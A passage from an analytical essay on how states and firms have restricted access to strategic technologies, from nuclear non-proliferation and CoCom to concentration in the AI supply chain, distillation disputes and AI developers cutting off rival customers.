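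But cartels are hard to enforce. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 100 units of effort to the superpowers, and forcing one country to comply takes 10. If 30 countries want a bomb, coercing them all takes 300, so it isn't worth trying. If 25 of the 30 accept a good enough offer, coercing the rest takes only 50. Coe and Vaynman therefore see the treaty as a bargain with most countries that the superpowers enforced as a cartel against the few that wouldn't accept it. They find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that stayed out or cheated. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the system substantially reduced proliferation.

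The rival view is that most countries joined for their own safety. Two neighbours may each prefer that neither has a bomb, yet both will build one if each suspects the other. A treaty with inspections gives both a reason to hold back without any threat from a superpower. Other countries had no enemy that gave them reason to build a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes an admiral who was Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His remark is less conclusive than it sounds, because Brazil was running a secret uranium-enrichment programme at the time and did not join the treaty until 1998.

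Each view explains different countries. Most of the treaty's members never tried to build a bomb, so it would be odd to say that anyone suppressed them. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had dangerous enemies, never joined. South Korea and Taiwan also had dangerous enemies but gave up their programmes under American pressure, which fits the cartel view better. The clearest case of collusion came in 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Both governments pressed South Africa, and the test did not happen. South Africa later built six bombs anyway, but eventually dismantled them.

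The superpowers did not enforce the rules evenly. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons, and in the 1980s it went easy on Pakistan because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. This suggests that the superpowers cared about more than the number of nuclear states. It also makes it harder to know how many countries would have built a bomb without the system. From these cases, I would estimate a handful rather than dozens, since few countries needed coercion, though they included some of the most capable.

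Threats work better if a government can give in without admitting that it broke the rules. Much nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating easier to hide but also, as Pauly (2021) points out in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, easier to stop. A government that gets caught can claim that its plant was always for electricity and close it without the humiliation of backing down.

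### What the attack on Osirak achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Supporters of preventive attacks often credit the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

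*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds, using new Iraqi sources, that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. One way it separated uranium was with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the 1940s and later described publicly. Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, so supplier controls did little to stop it.

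The attack slowed the technical work but strengthened its political backing, and the second effect seems to have been larger. That judgement depends on whether Saddam Hussein would have ordered a weapons programme anyway. If he would have started one in 1983, for example, the attack gained time, because Iraq had to manage without the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no weapons programme existed in 1981 is strong, but it doesn't show what Saddam would have decided later. Stopping Iraq eventually took a war and years of intrusive inspections.

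Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that countries with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying their efforts. Syria had fewer such skills and built a reactor with North Korea's help. Israel destroyed it in 2007, and Syria is not known to have replaced it. Bombing should therefore work best against a country that could not have built its facilities by itself.

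### CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

The United States and its allies also tried to slow the Soviet Union's progress in other technologies. From 1950 to 1994, they used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom is a precedent for today's controls on AI chips. It was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the rules on its own companies. In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the machines' control systems.

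The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing. It copied IBM's designs, so it was usually working on machines that the Americans were about to replace. CoCom's export controls probably widened the gap by making chips and the tools to manufacture them scarce and expensive. But Soviet planners also gave factories little reason to innovate, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes. CoCom never aimed to deny the Soviet Union computers altogether, but when a technology is improving quickly, a military rival that stays five years behind can be nearly as badly off as one that doesn't have it.

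### Why some controls lasted longer than others

| Controls | How visible were the inputs? | Did users need tacit knowledge? | Who could supply them? | What did excluded states get? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery, 1719–1843 | Barely: machines left in pieces | Yes, and workers took it abroad | Many workshops, later Belgium too | Nothing | A modest delay |
| American bomb, 1945–1949 | Barely: Soviet territory was closed | Yes, but the Soviets had skilled physicists | The United States | An offer they distrusted | Four years |
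| Non-proliferation system, since 1970 | Fairly well: inspectors visit most plants | Yes | A few countries, which coordinate | Civilian technology, and protection for some | Few new nuclear states |
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Machine tools fairly well, chips barely | Yes | Western countries and Japan | Almost nothing | A delay of uncertain length |

Tacit knowledge was important in all four cases, but the results differed depending on whether the excluded state could get people who had it. French ironmasters could hire Welshmen, and the Soviet Union could train its own physicists. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but made little progress with them before it gave up its programme in 2003.

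Having few suppliers helps a state keep a technology from others only if those suppliers cooperate. Khan's network also sold to Iran and North Korea, which showed how much damage one defector could do. Visible inputs help a lot, because inspectors can visit an enrichment plant but can't search every fishing boat in the Channel.

The non-proliferation system was also the only one of the four to offer most of the excluded states something they valued enough to accept. This probably helped it more than any technical feature of uranium, because it left fewer countries to watch and threaten. But no plausible amount of civilian aid would have persuaded Stalin to leave the bomb to the Americans. Denial has worked mainly against middling powers that could do without the technology, while the leading rival has usually obtained it after a delay.

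None of these controls gave one country lasting dominance. Britain was still the leading industrial power when it lifted its last ban, but by 1913 the United States and Germany both had larger shares of world manufacturing. The American monopoly on the bomb was brief, and for much of it the United States had few bombs, about a dozen in 1947. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the government rejected a preventive war, which would have killed enormous numbers of people and might have left the Soviet army in control of Western Europe.

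The early nuclear powers together did better at keeping nuclear weapons from other states than the United States had done alone. In 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, including the rule that only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may have one. Those five had competed with one another for decades, and France and China had joined the treaty only in 1992.

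## Who controls the chips, computing capacity and distribution that AI rivals need?

A company that wants to build a rival AI model needs chips, data centres, electricity and a way to reach users. Several firms and governments could refuse to supply one of these. Meta has done this by barring other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp, although the European Commission has not yet ruled on whether this was illegal. American officials are investigating the chip designer Nvidia but have not accused it of breaking the law. For most other companies in the supply chain, there is evidence that they could exclude a rival, but not that they have.

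### From the mine to the data centre

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, printing the designs onto silicon with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of very fast "high-bandwidth" memory, a step called advanced packaging. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the finished chips in data centres and rent them to developers.

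Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to review mergers. The index squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds the squares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In high-bandwidth memory, one company has about 57 per cent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves their squares out of the sum, so the true index may be slightly higher.

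The shares and indices below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026, except the AI chip index, which is only the square of the leader's share. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Stage | Largest share | Index | Alternatives | How soon they could replace the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | Recovering it from alumina plants elsewhere | Several years |
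| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | None | Perhaps a decade or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Smaller packaging firms | Several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, 57% | 4,174 | Two other firms | A few years |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | At least 7,396 | AMD, and Google with Broadcom | A few years, if they can get memory and packaging |
| Cloud capacity | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | Smaller clouds, or a developer's own data centres | One to five years, depending on electricity |
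| Models | One firm, 19% | About 1,150 | About a dozen other providers | Already available for many tasks |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw materials. This is broadly right, but the pattern is uneven. Memory is less concentrated than the AI chips that use it, and copper refining scores only 2,584. The index also counts firms at most stages but countries for minerals. China processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which gives an index of 8,100. If ten competing Chinese firms shared that business equally, an index based on firms would be only about 810. Treating China as one supplier makes sense when assessing the risk of an export ban, such as the one it imposed on gallium sales to the United States in 2024, but less sense when assessing the risk that refiners will overcharge.

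The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models, so its customers are unusually ready to switch. The figure also excludes people who use ChatGPT's own app. Akimitsu also finds that model developers are becoming more concentrated by country, even though no single firm dominates. An index based on where the developers of leading models are located rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, and nearly all of these developers are in the United States and China.

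Akimitsu thinks the danger with minerals is losing the supply altogether, not paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.1 per cent, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip at all. Other countries could end this control over supply in time, because mining is less concentrated than processing. Graphite's concentration score, for instance, is 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing.

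Electricity is scarce even though no one has a monopoly on it. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. The queue protects companies that already have large data centres, even if they do nothing to lengthen it.

A supplier also needs a motive to exclude someone. ASML has a monopoly because nobody else has managed to build machines like its own, and it sells no AI models. It would lose money by refusing a chipmaker's order, so it has little reason to refuse one unless a government tells it to. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have more complicated motives, because they rent computing capacity to developers whose models compete with theirs.

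### Why a few developers might take most of the market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that economies of scale and scope may push the market for AI models towards greater concentration. To illustrate economies of scale, suppose training a model costs $500 million, and answering one customer's questions for a year costs $50. A developer with a million customers has an average cost of $550 per customer, while one with 100 million has an average cost of $55. The larger developer could profit by charging $60, a price that would ruin the smaller one. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write code, translate letters and summarise contracts, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many products.

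Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market might tip, meaning that an early lead would keep growing until one firm had most of the customers. More customers bring in more money for training and, as with Google's search engine, more data for improving the product.

So far the evidence is against the market tipping towards a dominant firm. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. A year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 per cent. Elon Musk's company xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after he founded it. But prices had fallen so low that they barely covered the cost of running the models, let alone training them. Developers can't keep prices that low indefinitely without patient investors, so fierce competition could still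 end with only a few firms left.

Another concern is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain. Suppose a cloud company makes $20 million a year by renting chips to a developer whose model costs the cloud company $30 million a year in lost sales. If the developer has nowhere else to rent chips, the cloud company gains $10 million a year by refusing to rent to it. If the developer can easily go elsewhere, the cloud company loses $20 million a year by refusing. So a cloud company has more reason to exclude rivals during a chip shortage.

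Vertical integration can also lower prices. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and supplying it costs nothing. If one monopolist sells computing capacity to another that sells the service, each adds a markup. The first charges $50 per unit, the second charges $75, and customers buy 25 units. If they merged, they would charge $50, sell 50 units and increase their combined profit from $1,875 to $2,500. The benefit is smaller if companies already compete at either stage, as they do in the market for models.

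The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that market power in AI can both raise the technology's price and harm the workers it displaces. Suppose an AI system costs $10 to supply and can do a job for which an employer pays $100. The displaced worker finds another job that pays $70, and so loses $30. If several developers compete, the employer may pay about $10 for the AI and save $90, much more than the worker loses. A monopolist could charge $95. The employer would still replace the worker but would save only $5, and the developer would take most of the gain. If the developer were foreign, the employer's country would be $25 worse off.

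### The cost of changing supplier

Companies that build an AI model into their work have to spend money to change supplier. Their staff have written instructions that suit that model, and their engineers may have connected it to other software or trained a version of it on the company's own data. If a rival's model would save a company $2,000 a month but switching costs $60,000, the switch takes two and a half years to pay for itself. A new developer's model therefore has to be much better or cheaper to win such a customer.

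Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how these switching costs affect a customer's leverage over its current supplier. In the model, the supplier first decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If something goes wrong and the customer has evidence, it can recover part of its loss, but switching costs reduce the amount because the customer can't credibly threaten to leave.

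Burnat and Davidson divide the share of a loss that a customer can recover by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. In their example, a customer with evidence recovers half its loss when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. Evidence is worth less at the higher switching cost, so the customer monitors less. The supplier then faces a smaller risk of penalties and spends less on prevention, and the chance of harm rises from 27 to 37 per cent. Adding strong independent audits when *s* is 1 reduces the chance of harm to zero.

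The example uses invented numbers, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect. Audits would also not help a new developer win the customer. For that, customers need to be able to take their data and customised tools with them. However, some switching costs are hard to avoid, because tailoring a model to a customer makes it more useful as well as harder to leave. A supplier that expects to keep its customers may also offer them a low price at first.

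### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Other chip companies use the site to test models and make them run faster on their hardware.

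Nvidia might use the website to protect its chip business. Even without removing anything from the site, it could give developers a reason to choose its chips if new models ran well on them on the day of release but took a month to run well on AMD's. AMD might also hesitate to share its plans with a website owned by its main competitor.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will continue to support every developer's models and every manufacturer's chips, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. Outsiders would easily notice if Nvidia broke this promise by banning AMD's software, but they would have much more trouble noticing if it assigned its best engineers to its own chips and left AMD's users waiting. Nvidia could also say that it was just serving the larger group of customers first.

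There is also a good case for the deal. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open-weight models, so it has reason to keep the website popular and can afford to improve it. Supporters also say the purchase would strengthen American open-weight models against Chinese ones. Developers could move to another website fairly easily, because anyone can copy a model's weights if its licence allows, but it would be harder to move the community that tests and discusses the models. The chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were among Hugging Face's investors in 2024. If they still own shares, some of what Nvidia pays will go to its competitors.

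The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. The department is also examining whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. If it did, a company that preferred another firm's networking equipment might have had to buy Nvidia's anyway. Nvidia says it favours the customers it thinks will use the chips soonest, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kirkwood (2025) in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. That would be sensible during a shortage, because fewer chips would sit unused, but it also gives Nvidia a lot of discretion.

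By late October 2026, the Justice Department had not sued, and NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* says the inquiry may not lead to any action. The Indian Express expected European regulators to look at the deal too, but none seems to have announced a review by then. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

### Investing in a rival or hiring its staff

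Large technology companies also own stakes in the developers that compete with them. By September 2024, Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. Nvidia also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, which both buy its chips. Kirkwood reports that Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

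Owning a stake in a rival can weaken competition even if the investor never gives the rival an order. If a cloud company owns a quarter of a rival developer and takes a customer worth $100 from it, the cloud company's stake loses $25 of value. Its net gain is only $75, so it has less reason to compete for the customer. An investor might also learn a rival's plans or press it to rent computing capacity only from the investor.

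Technology companies' investments in AI developers may also help competition, because a developer needs huge sums for training before it has anything to sell, and few investors can provide them. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might have been a much weaker competitor to Google. A developer whose investors compete with one another, as Anthropic's do, is also less dependent on any one of them. These investments give technology companies some ability to restrain a rival, but they don't show that any company has done so.

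Korinek and Vipra describe another kind of deal as "acquisitions-by-proxy". In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been developing its own models, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Each start-up survived but lost many of the people who had made it a potential competitor.

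A licence combined with job offers may avoid a merger review, or at least leave regulators arguing about whether they have the power to act. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024.

Employees should be free to change jobs, and a struggling start-up may have no better way to repay its investors. Its engineers may also achieve more at a company with more chips.

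Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that makes AI chips, shows why such cases are hard to judge. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* puts the price at $20 billion and says the hires included Groq's chief executive. The Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia offered more of its main AI chips to customers who also bought Groq processors. If so, Nvidia was promoting Groq's product, whereas the buyer in a killer acquisition shuts the product down. But customers would still have lost an independent alternative to Nvidia.

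### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp and offers its own chatbot, Meta AI, inside it. Until October 2025, other companies could reach WhatsApp users through Meta's service for businesses. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* lists ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity among the chatbots that did so, and says Meta had given some AI companies technical help. On 15 October, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose chatbots. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp.

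Meta banned only companies that mainly offered AI, and so competed with Meta AI. A shop or an airline could still use another company's AI model to answer its customers. This suggests that Meta wanted to exclude rivals, not just reduce the number of messages.

After the European Commission objected to Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta let them back in March 2026 but charged them a fee. The Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, as saying the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

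Meta says that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots put technical pressure on the service. The Commission rejected these arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta has a point about the fee, since a company that builds and runs a network should normally be able to charge for it. But a reasonable fee would cover the cost of carrying the messages and be low enough that Meta AI could pay it and still make a profit.

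The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp is stronger for ChatGPT, which has its own popular app, than for a little-known start-up. Under EU law, though, that argument may not matter much. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a dominant company usually has to share something only if its competitors can't manage without it, but that this test is easier to meet when the company has granted access and then withdraws it. This rule protects businesses that relied on the access, but it may also discourage other companies from ever opening their networks.

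The European Commission's order against Meta is only the second of its kind under rules dating from 2003. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) says the order was urgent because rivals could lose a fast-moving market long before an ordinary investigation ends. Netscape had the same problem with Microsoft. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta has said it will appeal. The Commission has found only that Meta "at first sight" broke the law. Meta did keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp for a time, but it is not certain that any of them lost enough users to make a lasting difference.

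## Can AI developers stop rivals from using or copying their models?

The surest way for AI developers to keep a model from competitors is not to release it. If they do release it, they can refuse to sell it to a rival, but they have much less control over what people do with the answers it has already given. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers, but at least one rival has admitted breaking this ban, and it is unclear whether a court would enforce it.

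Distillation works because a strong model's answers make good training material. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes other ways to use a competitor's model. A company can have the model label data, write practice textbooks or filter out poor text. It can also build a popular product on the competitor's model, then switch to its own model and keep the customers.

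Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model and sells the model's answers for 5 cents each. A rival that buys 800,000 answers for training pays only $40,000. The developer would like to charge the rival far more, because it could lose many customers to a model trained on those answers, but it may not be able to tell the rival's order from a bank's. If it raised the price for everyone, it would lose ordinary business. So it sells the answers cheaply and forbids customers to use them to build competing models.

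### What the developers' terms forbid

In July 2026, OpenAI's consumer terms banned customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its *Services Agreement* has a similar ban for businesses, with a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appear to be older, specified two exceptions: customers could train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute them, and they could further train OpenAI's own models.

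Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service to develop competing models or replicate Google's. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also cover competing products and services. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so a start-up that used Anthropic's model Claude to write the software for a rival assistant could be in breach even if it trained no model. In practice, Anthropic has sold Claude to several makers of coding assistants, but those companies depend on Anthropic continuing to tolerate them.

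By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, explicitly allows others to distil its R1 model. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Meta's early licences for its open-weight Llama models banned customers from using the models to improve other language models. In 2024 Meta began to allow this, provided that customers gave any resulting model they distributed a name beginning with "Llama".

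### Would a court enforce these terms?

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, no developer had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke its terms. Developers had only suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley think the developers had good reason not to sue.

Copyright is the usual way to stop copying, but developers probably have no copyright in their models' answers. American law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think a model's weights are probably unprotected too, because an automated process sets their individual values. In any case, Anthropic's terms give the customer ownership of the answers.

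A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. Most American courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them. However, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, which may include a claim that a user broke a ban on copying uncopyrighted text. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies.

Judges are also suspicious of terms that restrict competition. In 1999, an appeals court found that a maker of telephone switching equipment had misused its copyright by licensing its software only for use with its own hardware. In 2024, another court refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave companies better access to its data if they agreed not to compete with it.

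A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer posts ChatGPT's answers online, a rival can train on them without having agreed to OpenAI's terms.

These arguments cast doubt on the terms but do not make them void. A developer would have a better case against a company that opened an account, accepted the terms and then systematically broke them. The developer may also benefit from the terms without going to court, since a start-up with little money may not want to be the test case. Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about their conclusion, because developers use the same contracts to forbid harmful uses. They would rather legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

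Later developments have not settled the question. In 2026 Elon Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Rather than sue xAI, OpenAI cited the admission as a reason for ending a contract with another company that Musk's SpaceX had bought. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on OpenAI's outputs. If the commission adopted her view, the government might be able to act where OpenAI's own contract claim would fail.

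Other proposals would weaken the terms. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Without a penalty, a company loses little by including a term that it expects a judge to throw out. Newman and Sawicki see limited potential in better ways of obtaining users' consent.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic cut off customers

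A developer can stop serving a customer without a court's permission. Cursor, a coding program, lets users choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already merged with xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day.

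In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited xAI's breach and accused Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought it. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI offered the longest notice the contract provided for, but refused to supply any future models, including its forthcoming Astra.

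According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI's models would disappear from Cursor's menu, but programmers could still connect the supported ones through their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor also had other suppliers, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was training a model jointly with SpaceX.

OpenAI's reason is believable given Musk's admission, but it also had a commercial motive, because it sells Codex, a coding assistant that competes with Cursor. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor, so the models' answers will still appear in software that SpaceX owns. This weakens the security argument a little, but the policy isn't necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI can monitor and suspend individual accounts more easily than one enormous account.

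Anthropic had similarly cut access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding assistant, in June 2025. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company lost nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing capacity and a preference for lasting partnerships, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

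Windsurf's users could still reach Claude by paying for their own Anthropic accounts. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* notes that this was a particular obstacle for people on free plans and trials, who lost built-in access entirely. Windsurf could also offer other developers' models. But it had no direct access to Claude 4 at launch, although Cursor and two other competitors seemed to have it, according to The American Bazaar. This suggests that the shortage of capacity was not the main reason for cutting Windsurf off.

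OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired Mohan. The start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic therefore seems to have objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf rather than to Windsurf itself.

If an AI developer cuts off start-ups that its rivals buy, those rivals may offer less for start-ups that rely on its models. Suppose a coding start-up is worth $3 billion with access to Claude and $2 billion without it. A rival developer that expects Anthropic to withdraw Claude will bid at most $2 billion, while a buyer that doesn't compete with Anthropic can bid up to $3 billion. Start-ups can protect themselves by supporting several models from the beginning, as Cursor did.

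Anthropic's standard terms now require it to give 30 days' notice if it ends a contract without alleging a breach. They still let Anthropic suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is building a competing product.

### The dispute over distillation

When a developer distils its own model, it can use internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. A competitor usually sees only the finished answers. Those answers can still be valuable, but to train on them the competitor needs a decent model of its own and enough chips.

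Accusations against Chinese developers became prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its models on output from OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same announcement, Anthropic defended American limits on chip exports to China, as a page from Fudan University points out. Anthropic benefits from those limits because they restrain its competitors, but that doesn't make its figures wrong.

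DeepSeek has said that it did not train R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model may have included AI-generated text. Outsiders cannot easily check either company's claims. Anthropic can count the questions sent from an account, but it cannot see what the company using it does with the answers.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, to detect distillation that broke their terms. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, welcomed this as a strong first step. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites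 an official American estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year. That estimate must depend on how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid American prices, which is very hard to know.

It is reasonable for competitors to share evidence of fake accounts, just as banks warn one another about fraud. It would be different if the developers all agreed to refuse a particular customer. Windsurf could offer other models when Anthropic cut it off, but a start-up refused by every leading developer would have to rely on open-weight models or build its own. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team monitors collaboration in AI but would not comment on this arrangement.

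### How much does distillation help a follower?

Early experiments suggested that distillation copies a model's style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the smaller models' answers compared well with ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from a better base model than from imitation.

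Distillation can do more for a narrow skill. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba, another Chinese company. One copy, trained by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check, solved 47 per cent of the problems from a difficult 2024 mathematics competition. A second copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, solved 72.6 per cent.

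The experiment shows that training on a capable model's answers can improve another model a great deal, at least in mathematics. But the answers came from DeepSeek's own model, and they were used to train a model that Alibaba had already spent heavily to develop, so the experiment doesn't show how much any Chinese developer gained from Claude or ChatGPT. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers. Judging by the number of exchanges alone, MiniMax could have gained substantially. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contribute little to a general model, though they might matter more if they all concerned one skill.

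I suspect distillation saves a capable follower months of work on particular skills but cannot turn a weak developer into a strong one. If so, stopping it would slow the best Chinese developers without removing them from the competition.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Rivals cannot copy a model's answers if they have no access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Because criminals could use such a model to break into computers, Anthropic gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

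If an attacker will have a comparable model in six months and a software company needs three months to repair its product, early access could prevent an attack. Non-members benefit too, because everyone who uses Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes it. Software companies can also check whether a reported flaw is real, which makes the security claim easier to test than most warnings about AI.

The selected companies still gained something their competitors could not buy. Suppose two firms sell software that searches for security flaws, and only one has Mythos Preview. That firm may find twice as many flaws and win the other's customers, even if their engineers are equally good. Glasswing's members included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, so the project was not simply a scheme to keep the model from rival developers. Smaller security companies outside the group had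 the most reason to complain.

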